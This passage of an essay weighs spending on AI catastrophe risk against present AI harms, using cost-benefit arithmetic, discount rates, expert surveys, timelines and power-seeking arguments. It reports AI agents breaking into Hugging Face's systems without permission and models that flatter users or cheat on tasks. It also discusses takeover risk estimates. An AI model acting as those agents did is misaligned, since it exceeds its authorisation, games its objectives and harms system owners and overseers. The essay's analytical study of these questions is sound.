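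At $10 million per life, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion. Valuing everyone in the world at the same rate gives about $80 quadrillion, so a total in the quintillions would have to include future people or assume extraordinary growth. A policy may save little or none of the value at stake, which was Nordhaus's point about asteroids nobody can deflect. A rule that cost investors $3 trillion would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.09 percentage points to be worth it for Americans alive today.

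### What safety spending achieves

Every version of the argument therefore depends on how much spending would reduce the risk, which nobody has measured. Jones assumes a curve relating spending to risk, and tries a wide range of values because he has no data to fit it to. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge set of worlds that match everything we know about ours, and claim that their package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one world in a thousand. This thought experiment explains what a reduction of 0.1 percentage points means, but gives little reason to believe that the package would achieve it.

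More elaborate models also have to assume how much safety research reduces the danger. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI company that divides its computing power between customers, research to make its systems more capable, and research to make them safe. Moving computing power from customers to safety research early on lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger was smaller to begin with. These gains are far larger than Shulman and Thornley expect, but they follow from the model's assumption about safety research, so they are not evidence that its effect is large.

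People deciding whether to work on AI safety often start with a small effect that sounds achievable. *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026) describes the reasoning of Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who announced a move into AI safety straight after winning a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Tsimerman reasoned that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. Gowers agreed to advise Tsimerman's new institute, though he remained unsure how worried to be. The multiplication is correct, but it assumes that mathematicians alone could achieve the minimum reduction that Shulman and Thornley expect from spending $400 billion on three different dangers.

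Defenders can reply that a government that spends nothing because the effect is unknown acts as though the effect were zero, and the first serious spending in a field rarely achieves nothing. The government can also spend in stages and fund research to show which methods work. This is a good argument for a budget of billions but a much weaker one for 1% of GDP, because at that scale the government would be paying for results that the early research had not yet shown to be possible.

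### The same money spent on malaria

Passing a cost-benefit test shows only that a policy is better than leaving the money with taxpayers, and another use of the money might do far more good. A reader made this objection to *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, arguing that the same money spent on global health would save vastly more lives, and with near-certainty.

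By Shulman and Thornley's figures, cutting the risk of a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points prevents 5 million expected deaths worldwide. A $400 billion package of measures that achieved this would cost $80,000 per life saved, or $16,000 if it cut the risk by 0.5 points. In Wilkinson's example, bednets save a life for $2,000. Even if the real cost is several times higher, bednets save lives for less than the package does on the cautious 0.1-point estimate.

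Airbags also fail this test, at $1.2 million per life saved. So does most safety spending in rich countries, because their governments put their own citizens first. Anyone who rejects AI safety spending for this reason should also reject airbags, or explain why a government may protect its own people from car crashes but not from AI.

A foundation that can give anywhere in the world does not have that excuse. At $2,000 a life, its $10 million would prevent 5,000 deaths from malaria. Counting only the eight billion people alive today, AI safety work would match that if it lowered the chance of extinction by about 1 in 1.6 million. The donor in the earlier example, who could lower it by one in a million, would save more expected lives by funding AI safety work than by buying bednets. A donor who could lower it by only one in ten million would save far more by buying bednets.

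The reader who raised the objection also listed three replies to it. Global health programmes might struggle to absorb hundreds of billions of dollars, it may be wise to spread money across different kinds of risk, and the comparison changes if future generations count. The first reply matters to a government with $400 billion but hardly at all to a foundation with $10 million. Counting future generations might well favour AI safety decisively, but it gives up the claim that the interests of people alive today are enough to make the case.

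### Everyone dying at once

The $10 million figure is estimated from the higher wages people accept for taking small personal risks of death, typically around 1 in 10,000 a year, and from what they pay for safer products to avoid such risks. Jones applies it to a risk a hundred times larger that would kill everyone at once. His model adjusts for the larger risk through η. Shulman and Thornley have little need to adjust for it, because their package would cost each American only about $120 a year.

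People might pay a different amount to avoid dying if everyone else would die too. A purely selfish person would pay the same, since a 1% chance of death is equally bad either way. But people also pay for safety to protect those who depend on them. Extinction would leave no one behind to suffer from the loss, though it would also kill the children they were trying to protect.

Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, looked for evidence in what governments pay to stop asteroids. She estimates that American programmes to find and deflect asteroids have cost about $3 billion and lowered the chance of one wiping out the US population over ten years by about 1.2 in 100,000. For a population of 340 million, that implies a value of about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of what Jones uses. At that value, Jones's baseline gives zero even on his own accounting, and Shulman and Thornley's package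 would be worth about $69 billion on their cautious assumptions, far less than its cost.

Low spending doesn't show that people care less about extinction, though. In a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites, 60% of American adults thought asteroid defence should be NASA's highest priority, and only 9% thought the agency should not work on it. She suggests the public may be bad at judging small probabilities, which would make its views a poor guide to how much governments ought to spend. Given the forecasts Jones starts from, she also accepts his main conclusion that society should be investing significantly in reducing the risk.

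Covid is an awkward precedent for a related reason. Jones notes that Americans in effect gave up about 4% of GDP to limit a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3%, and he infers that they would pay a lot to avoid a similar risk from AI. But people who stayed at home mainly protected themselves, and governments could give vaccines to their own citizens first. No country can keep the benefits of preventing extinction to itself. This doesn't undermine Shulman and Thornley's calculation, which counts only American lives and still finds that the benefits exceed the costs. But a small country doing the same calculation would count the full cost and only a tiny share of the benefit.

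Chevalier expects this to be a bigger problem for AI than for asteroids, because nobody makes money from an asteroid. If the United States slowed its own companies, other countries might take greater risks to get ahead, which would cancel some of the safety gained. As she wrote in September 2025, Congress and the president had maintained spending on asteroid defence in the 2026 budgets while cutting it on AI risk.

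## The case for putting present AI harms first

People who would put present AI harms first can point to damage that has already happened, while nobody has measured how much alignment work reduces the risk of catastrophe. They also argue that the victims have rights, that talk of extinction serves the interests of the companies responsible for the damage, and that a calculation with invented probabilities can justify anything. These arguments don't depend on one another, and some are much stronger than others.

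### Harms that people can count

In *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (Jacobin, 2026), Branko Marcetic doesn't dismiss the danger of superintelligent AI, but he thinks the debate about it is largely beside the point because AI is already doing immense harm as "flawed, error-ridden technology". In one example, which he takes from CNN, an analyst at a US special operations command used a chatbot in spring 2026 for a report on a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a false claim that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces prepared to board it. Military aircraft had already taken off when officials looked into the report and called off the operation.

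Marcetic also partly blames trust in an AI tool for an American strike that killed scores of schoolgirls in Iran. Military staff reportedly chose targets in a few minutes instead of hours, assuming that the tool would catch any errors. The remedy in such a case might be to restore the human checks without changing the AI.

He points out that a war between the United States and China could turn nuclear. An ordinary mistake by a system that nobody considers superintelligent might therefore cause a catastrophe. Better checks on military chatbots would make such a catastrophe less likely.

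Incidents like these don't show how common a problem is, but researchers have measured some other harms. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres where doctors had started using AI to spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the tool arrived and 22.4% afterwards. If dependence on AI caused the fall, about six patients in every hundred went home with a growth that the same doctors would once have found. The study compared two periods, so something else may have changed between them.

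In January 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group based its estimate on a sample of 20,000 Grok images. It did not establish how many of the 3 million were altered photographs of real people.

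Fortune (2026) reports 1.2 million layoffs at American companies in 2025, of which more than 50,000, or about 4%, were directly related to AI. The AI figure is less reliable than the medical one because it depends on the reasons employers give, and a manager might prefer to blame AI rather than poor sales.

People can also test remedies for harms like these. A hospital could have its doctors work without AI one day a week and see whether they start finding more growths. X restricted Grok's image tool later in January, and researchers could draw a new sample to see what difference that made. A foundation that paid for either test might know within a year whether its money had helped, but it might never know whether money spent on alignment research had helped.

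The economist Daron Acemoglu (2026), in *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, blames some of these failures on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for scoring well on some measure, such as user approval or the number of tasks completed. A model can often score well by flattering the user or cheating on the task. He gives the example of AI agents at OpenAI that pursued a goal by breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without permission. Their reasoning logs included the words "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Acemoglu calls this distorted intelligence. He wants companies to use measures that are harder to game and to confine models to clearly defined areas such as legal work.

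In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, Gans (2026) replies that AI safety researchers have always worried about this. In Nick Bostrom's example, a very capable AI with the goal of making paperclips turns everything it can reach into paperclips. A system can be both distorted and superintelligent, so cheating by present systems is also some evidence for the long-term danger. Gans also dislikes the proposal to confine AI to approved uses, because it would leave experimentation to a few people.

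Acemoglu sees no compelling evidence that models would escape human control if companies trained and monitored them better. But he calls preventing rogue superintelligence "more urgent" than the broader question of whose interests AI serves, so his view only partly supports the case for putting present harms first.

### Claims that other people's gains cannot cancel

Many critics of longtermism appeal to rights to argue that people suffering now should come first, since evidence of their suffering cannot establish that priority by itself. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, set out the position of AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates the effects of automated systems. They object that longtermist cost-benefit calculations have no place for principles based on dignity and autonomy, and they want more attention for ethical views on which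 benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh the violation of a basic right. The philosopher Robert Nozick called such rights side-constraints, because they limit what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal, however good.

Suppose a city uses an AI system to detect benefit fraud. The system wrongly cuts off 200 families, but it saves $5 million a year, which pays for a clinic that helps 2,000 others. Someone adding up costs and gains might keep the system. But if the 200 families have a right to their benefits, the city has to stop cutting them off and find the money for the clinic somewhere else.

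Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, objects that extinction gets attention that other dangers do not. Belshaw, in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, quotes her argument that AI already threatens or harms low-wage workers, Black people, women and disabled people, among others. She says that waiting for a danger that also reaches the most privileged person in the world implies that these harms don't matter until then. HOLO's *Émile P. Torres Critiques Elitist AI Safety Open Letter* (2023) records a similar complaint from the philosopher Émile Torres, who thought prominent people had signed a letter about extinction because extinction would affect them directly.

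Side-constraints apply most clearly to whoever is doing the harm, here the city and perhaps the company that sold it the system. A foundation that gives $10 million to alignment research instead of legal aid hasn't cut off anybody's benefits. A critic of the foundation must also appeal to a duty to protect people from harm by others. The philosopher Henry Shue argued for such a duty in *Basic Rights* (1980). He held that every basic right comes with duties not to deprive people of what they have a right to, to protect them from others who might, and to help them if protection fails. A regulator clearly has a duty to protect. But neither a regulator nor a foundation can protect everyone, and the duty alone doesn't determine which victims to help first.

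Shue later applied similar ideas to climate change in *Subsistence Emissions and Luxury Emissions* (1993), where he objected to looking for the cheapest cuts in emissions without asking what the emissions are for. The cheapest cut might come from a poor farmer's rice paddy rather than a rich driver's second car, even though the farmer needs the rice to live. Simon Caney, in *Climate Change, Human Rights and Moral Thresholds* (2010), argued that climate change threatens the rights to life, health and subsistence, and that a policy that violates these rights is wrong even if its total benefits exceed its costs.

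The argument that people shouldn't be made to suffer for somebody else's benefit usually supported doing more for the future in the climate dispute, but in the AI dispute people often use it to favour the present. Caney, who rejects δ, gives people born later the same rights as people alive now. The difference is partly due to who gains and who loses. Rich countries have gained most from burning fossil fuels, and many of the victims will be poor people born later. With AI, companies and their customers gain now, while many of the people harmed are also alive now and gain little. The argument applies regardless of when the victims live, so the climate version doesn't support ranking present victims above later ones.

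### Who sets the agenda

AlgorithmWatch's paper argues that extinction is a convenient danger for AI companies to discuss, because their profits are safe if AI remains controllable and will no longer matter if it doesn't. A rule against discriminatory hiring software, by contrast, would cost them money this year. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues more harshly that the people building AI present themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians by warning of catastrophe. In its account, that role requires huge investment and very little regulation. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, says such warnings draw attention away from data centres and the use of AI in war, among other things.

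The AI ethicist Timnit Gebru and Torres make a related charge about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do practically any intellectual task. According to Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they argue that companies pursuing AGI call themselves safety organisations while "creating unsafe products, centralizing power, and evading accountability". They also object on engineering grounds that nobody can design proper tests for a system that is supposed to do everything, because nobody can list what it should and should not be used for. A hospital can check how well a program finds tumours in X-rays because the program has a definite job. Gebru and Torres therefore want researchers to build systems with a well-defined purpose.

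Their paper traces the pursuit of AGI to twentieth-century eugenics through seven movements, from transhumanism to longtermism, whose initials spell TESCREAL. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan questions how informative the label is. Someone who worries about alignment failure could fully accept the objection about testing, which doesn't depend on that history.

There is some evidence of political influence. Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, had directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment. In 2022, its fellowship programme placed an adviser with the US senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. This shows that people worried about extinction had access to lawmakers, but not that the access changed any law or that AI companies were behind it.

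In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) replies to the accusation that executives talk about extinction to raise share prices, distract from present harms or get rivals banned. He first points to people who don't profit from such warnings. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company ties, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of deep learning, left Google in 2023 to warn about the danger. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and risked losing $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a promise not to criticise it. By contrast, Yann LeCun, another of the field's founders, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried.

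Alexander also argues that the executives held these views before they had companies to promote. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, took part in a long debate about the risk in 2013, when neither Anthropic nor OpenAI existed and he had no job in the technology industry.

This is good evidence that executives did not invent the danger as a sales pitch. It is a weaker answer to AlgorithmWatch, whose argument would hold even if every executive were sincere. Someone can sincerely fear extinction and still find it more comfortable to discuss than a discrimination lawsuit. Critics can also ask what a company wants done about the danger, since a limit that delays its own next model would set it back, while a licence that only the biggest companies can afford may help it.

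Writers on the political left disagree about this. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), by Richard Seymour, treats extinction warnings as a claim that the industry's work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. A day later the magazine published Leigh Phillips's reply, *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), which accepts that the industry exaggerates but argues that the dangers are real and calls on unions and governments to confront them. Distrust of AI companies is a reason to regulate them, and it applies to a dangerous future model at least as much as to a faulty chatbot.

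### Calculations with invented inputs

Critics of the method object that the numbers in the case for alignment work are made up. AlgorithmWatch's paper distinguishes the probability that a coin lands heads, which anyone can check by tossing it many times, from the probability of an AI catastrophe, which researchers get by asking experts for their opinions. Multiplying even a 1% chance of catastrophe by a practically unlimited number of future people gives an expected harm that outweighs any present harm. The objection is strongest against longtermism and weaker against Jones or Shulman and Thornley, whose arguments don't depend on future people.

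The paper also describes a longer route to disaster, in which human rights violations weaken democracy, weakened democracies fail to cooperate, and the world then cannot deal with threats to its existence. It suggests that longtermists may neglect this route because it is harder to model. As an invented example, suppose a grant to a human rights group has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing serious democratic decline, such a decline has a 1 in 100 chance of causing cooperation to fail, and that failure has a 1 in 10 chance of leading to extinction. The grant then lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million, the same reduction as the alignment donor's in the earlier example, and nobody could show that either figure was wrong.

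Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, made a similar complaint about climate models. In *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?* (2013), he called models like Nordhaus's DICE "close to useless" for analysing policy. He argued that modellers choose inputs such as δ more or less arbitrarily, that their damage formulas have hardly any basis in theory or data, and that the models provide no information about the chance of a catastrophe, which he considered the most important part. He thought the models gave a false impression of knowledge and precision.

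Pindyck supported a carbon tax, and did not conclude that governments should concentrate on damage they can already measure. In *The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited* (2019), he asked experts how likely they thought extreme outcomes were, such as a loss of 20% of world output. Their answers implied a social cost of carbon of $200 or more per tonne of carbon dioxide, or $80 to $100 after he removed outliers and kept only the most confident experts. Pindyck, a prominent critic of false precision in climate economics, was therefore relying on expert opinion, which AlgorithmWatch distrusts when the subject is AI. He thought relying on opinion openly was more honest than using a model.

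Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, suggests breaking the risk into parts. He defines risk as the probability of a hazard multiplied by the value and vulnerability of what is exposed to it. If someone uses AI to design a virus that could kill everybody, the immediate hazard is the virus, and AI may only have let people make it sooner than they would have without AI. Benthall concludes that anyone serious about this danger should urgently want better public health institutions and rules that deter people from making such viruses, with or without AI.

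That is sensible advice, and a government can follow it without first agreeing on a probability for AI catastrophe. It also resembles Shulman and Thornley's package, most of which pays for defences against pandemics. The advice offers less protection against an AI system that resists human control. Benthall wants more research on human resilience to that danger, including whether people could sabotage the supply of energy and components that such a system would need.

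Some versions of the complaint about method target a position few people hold. *The longtermist fear of a future malevolent superintelligence is hindering our progress* (2024), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, claims that longtermists want a discount rate of zero and therefore cannot weigh survival against anything else. But δ can be zero without r being zero, and longtermists can still weigh outcomes by their probability. CEPS also accuses longtermists of overlooking pandemics and climate change, although Ord and others rank engineered pandemics among the greatest risks.

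### Large dangers that nobody has measured

A harm can be easy to measure and still be comparatively small. Suppose each of the 50,000 AI-related layoffs cost the worker $100,000, an invented figure. The total would be $5 billion. With American lives valued at $3.4 quadrillion in all, as before, a 1 in 680,000 chance of extinction would be an equally large expected loss. A 1 in 10,000 chance would be an expected loss 68 times as large.

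People who would start with present harms can answer, as Nordhaus did about asteroids, that size alone doesn't justify spending. They can also say that the layoffs are only a small part of the harm, and that nobody has put a number on most of the rest. Loi and colleagues themselves complain that big hypothetical numbers draw attention away from immediate effects that are harder to quantify. That is fair, but it weakens the argument from evidence. Damage to dignity or democracy may be serious, yet it is hard to measure, and a foundation would struggle to show that its money had reduced it, so funders would again be relying on judgement.

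The people who might die in an AI catastrophe also have rights. Most of those at risk in the next few decades are already alive, and hardly any have agreed to the risk. They include the workers and disabled people Whittaker wants to protect. Torres accepts that marginalised people would die along with everyone else, but adds that they also lose if society continues to ignore them and spends the money on hypothetical dangers.

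Someone who bases priorities on rights needs to explain how likely a danger must be before people can demand protection from it. Shue answered this for climate change in *Deadly Delays, Saving Opportunities* (2010), arguing that society should act promptly, without waiting for exact probabilities, if the possible losses are massive, the cost of preventing them is not excessive, and people understand how the losses would come about and can see the conditions for them developing.

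Shue's test is useful for AI, although he did not write it for that purpose. The losses would be massive, and funding alignment research would cost little compared with cutting the world's emissions. It is much less clear that people understand how the catastrophe would happen. The Hugging Face break-in shows that an AI system can pursue a narrow goal by means its makers never authorised. It doesn't show that a system could keep doing so while governments and companies tried to stop it.

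Disagreement on that point may matter more than disagreement about rights. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, including 209 conclusions about extinction risk. It found that optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable but disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. Values played a larger part in arguments about AI companions, where guests disagreed over whether a relationship with a machine can be a genuine human good. The podcast favours scientific and technical arguments, so its guests may care less about rights than campaigners do. But a campaigner who came to expect an AI catastrophe within ten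 years would have a strong reason to change priorities, even if their beliefs about justice stayed the same.

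## How soon and how likely an AI catastrophe is

An AI catastrophe ten years away is a stronger reason to act than one a century away, but how much stronger depends on the discount rate. Suppose $1 billion spent now could either save 10,000 lives for certain or slightly lower the chance that something kills all eight billion people at a later date. With no delay, lowering the risk saves more expected lives if the cut is larger than 1.25 in a million, because 10,000 is that fraction of eight billion. With a delay of t years, the cut has to be (1 + r)^t times as large:

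| Years until the catastrophe | Cut needed at 1.4% (Stern) | Cut needed at 5.5% (Nordhaus) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 in a million | 1.25 in a million |
| 10 | 1.4 in a million | 2.1 in a million |
| 20 | 1.7 in a million | 3.6 in a million |
| 50 | 2.5 in a million | 18 in a million |
| 100 | 5 in a million | 264 in a million |

These figures are only illustrative, and they discount lives at the same rate as money, which is disputed.

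Suppose also that the $1 billion removes one ten-thousandth of the risk of catastrophe. If the danger is ten years away and the probability of catastrophe (p) is 10%, the cut is 10 in a million, which is easily enough at either Stern's or Nordhaus's discount rate. If p is 1%, the cut is 1 in a million, which is too small at either rate. The two rates give different answers only if p is between about 1.4% and 2.1%. If the danger is a hundred years away, the cut is large enough at Stern's rate for any p above 5%, but too small at Nordhaus's rate even if the catastrophe is otherwise certain. The discount rate can therefore decide the choice when the danger is distant, but it hardly matters when the danger is near, because the choice then depends mainly on p.

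### When advanced AI might arrive

Several forecasters brought their dates forward in November 2026. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. All of its forecasters think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

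Their main reason was an estimate by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. METR thought Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large effect from AI was under 4% in even the most aggressive of the AI Futures Project's models. Lifland and colleagues then extrapolated several trends and got dates for the superhuman researcher ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028. The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's reports about its own work.

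Such forecasts can also change a lot in a few months. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months.

Other people who follow the field closely are less sure about 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year somewhat below 50%. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

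Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives 2040 as his median estimate for full automation. In a conversation with Kokotajlo, which Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil said the main disagreement is over a feedback loop in which AI keeps making AI research more efficient without needing much more computing power or real-world data. Erdil gave this a 10–20% chance over the next three years, and Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%. Naam (2026) had made a sceptic's case about the same loop in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* in September, before METR's estimate appeared. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, takes the possibility seriously but argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

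*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a much larger survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers that 2,778 researchers gave in October 2023. The survey asked one group when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the group's combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. It asked another group the same about every job, and that forecast did not reach 50% until 2116. A job is more or less a collection of tasks, so much of the gap may come from the wording, though Grace and colleagues could not explain it.

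The difference between the survey's two dates affects how much the discount rate matters. For a catastrophe in 2047, the break-even cut in risk is 1.7 in a million at Stern's rate and 3.8 in a million at Nordhaus's. For one in 2116, it is 4.4 in a million at Stern's rate and about 155 in a million at Nordhaus's. Switching from Stern's rate to Nordhaus's therefore multiplies the required cut by about 2 or about 35, depending on which survey question the date comes from.

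The calculation doesn't have to assume a single date. Suppose half of the cut in risk applies to a catastrophe in ten years and half to one in a hundred. The total cut then has to be about 2.2 in a million at Stern's rate and 4.2 in a million at Nordhaus's, compared with 264 in a million at Nordhaus's rate for a danger that is definitely a century away. At a high discount rate the distant possibility hardly counts, so a person who is very unsure about the date should mostly pay attention to the near one.

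### From advanced AI to catastrophe

None of these dates is a forecast of catastrophe. Mowshowitz points out that people use "timelines" to mean the time until AI has some capability, until humans can no longer change course, until AI is visibly in charge, or until everyone is dead. When Patel introduced Kokotajlo as believing that AI is likely to kill everyone within a few years, Kokotajlo disagreed and said that people will probably lose control to misaligned AI in a couple of years unless AI companies slow down substantially.

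Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher on the OpenAI Foundation's board, said in an interview (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026) that there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover within a year nearer to 10% than to 1%. Constantin notes in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026) that Christiano was speaking as a private citizen.

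Dividing the 10% takeover risk by the one-in-three chance of superintelligence doesn't give a reliable 30% chance of takeover if superintelligence arrives. The one-in-three figure assumes no slowdown, and Christiano said the takeover risk would be significantly more than 10% if developers raced ahead without precautions. A takeover might also leave most people alive, so neither the 10% nor the 30% can be used directly as the probability of eight billion deaths.

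Money can also achieve less if a catastrophe is closer. Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their training methods until they can protect those methods from theft. According to Constantin, he thinks fixing the companies' security would take at least months, possibly six to 12. If an AI takeover came within the year, a grant for that work might arrive too late to help. The date therefore probably matters more for how long people have to prepare than for discounting.

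### What the surveys measured

Estimates of the probability itself come from different people, who were often thinking about different outcomes. Grace and colleagues asked their researchers about extinction, and also report the results of a forecasting tournament held in 2022. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. The main results were:

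| Who answered | Outcome | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | Extinction or a similarly bad outcome | Mostly none | Median 5%, or 10% in one wording |
| AI experts in the tournament | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| Experts (Saeri and colleagues) | Misalignment causing, for example, over 1 million deaths or $100 billion of losses | 2030 | Mean of about 17%, or 9% with mitigation |

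AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains how Grace's team tried to avoid hearing mainly from people who were already worried. They wrote to about 20,000 researchers, paid those who took part, and didn't mention risk in the invitation. About 15% responded. Among respondents who had given little or very little thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median risk estimate was still 5%.

That is good evidence that worried researchers did not push the result up, but it also means that 5% may have been little more than a first impression for many respondents. The median was 5% in 2016 and 2022 as well, although AI changed enormously over those years. AI Impacts treats the forecasts as rough estimates and argues that they are mainly useful for disproving the idea that nobody working in AI is worried.

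The answers were not entirely consistent either. When some respondents were asked for the chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment, 47% gave at least 10%. When others were asked for the chance that this would happen because people could not control AI, 51% gave at least 10%. The second outcome is one form of the first, so it can't be more likely. The gap may be chance, since different people answered the two questions, but it would be a mistake to read much into a difference as small as 5% versus 7%.

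The gap between the researchers and the superforecasters is harder to dismiss. Superforecasters have strong records of predicting other events, and their median was about a thirteenth of the researchers' 5%. The estimates differ partly because the tournament asked only about extinction, while the researchers could include permanent disempowerment. For a danger 65 years away, a thirteenfold difference in p affects the break-even calculation as much as the difference between Stern's and Nordhaus's discount rates.

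Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. Over three rounds, the experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk, but each estimated likelihoods only for risks in their own area. Those who judged misalignment therefore knew the subject, but they may have chosen to study it because they already thought it dangerous.

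The panel also counted events far smaller than extinction as catastrophes. At $10 million a life, a loss of $100 billion equals 10,000 deaths, the same number that the $1 billion in the break-even calculation would prevent for certain. A million deaths is a hundred times as bad on that scale. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent. They also note that forecasting tournaments gave probabilities of only 0.01–0.35% by 2030 for catastrophes that kill at least 800 million people.

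The fall from about 17% to 9% is an estimate of how much protection might achieve, which anyone setting a budget needs to know. The higher figure is for a future in which governments and companies carry on as they are, and the lower one is for a future in which they make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risk. Saeri and colleagues deliberately left those efforts vague, so the experts may have imagined quite different policies, and nobody can calculate a reduction per dollar from the eight-point difference.

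Even with mitigation, the panel's experts gave inequality and unemployment an 11% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 and environmental harm a 12% chance, both higher than their figure for misalignment. On this evidence, harms that people usually think of as present and moderate may also have a small chance of becoming catastrophic.

### Whether AI would seek power

Many arguments for a high probability of catastrophe depend on a claim about what very capable AI would try to do. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines a version by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Its first premises are that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents, that there will be strong incentives to do so, and that agents with the right aims will be much harder to build than agents that merely look good enough to use. The remaining premises are that some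 agents with the wrong aims will seek power over people, that the problem will grow until humanity has no power left, and that this loss of power will be an existential catastrophe.

People usually defend the claims about aims and power-seeking by appealing to instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for achieving almost any goal. Thorstad thinks this is not enough, because the argument requires AI agents to want power so much that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

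In a well-known example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, someone asks a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it gives every living person tumours so that it can test treatments on them. Thorstad gave the same goal to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and asked whether it would consider inducing tumours. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Thorstad accepts that AI systems sometimes learn the wrong goal, like an agent in a game that collected keys when it was supposed to open chests. But many such cases involve very simple systems, and he expects the errors to become rarer as models grow more capable and train on a wider range of situations. Other researchers have tried to prove mathematically that agents would seek power under most possible goals, but Thorstad argues that these theorems also fail to show that catastrophe would follow.

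A chatbot's answer about an imaginary case is weak evidence of what an agent will do during a task. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems, for example, could probably have explained why break-ins are wrong. Kokotajlo and Erdil disagreed about how well the generally good behaviour of current AI predicts the way much more powerful systems would treat people. According to Patel's summary, Christiano thinks no single current approach has more than a 50% chance of keeping superintelligence under control.

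Thorstad's objection removes one reason to expect a catastrophe without showing that a catastrophe is unlikely. It could still lower someone's estimate a lot, because Carlsmith's argument has six steps whose probabilities multiply. If each step has an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance of catastrophe is about 26%. Lowering the two steps that rely on instrumental convergence to 20% each reduces it to about 1.6%. These percentages are invented, but for any danger in the next few decades, a drop that large would matter far more than the choice between Stern's and Nordhaus's discount rates.

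### Evidence that could narrow the range

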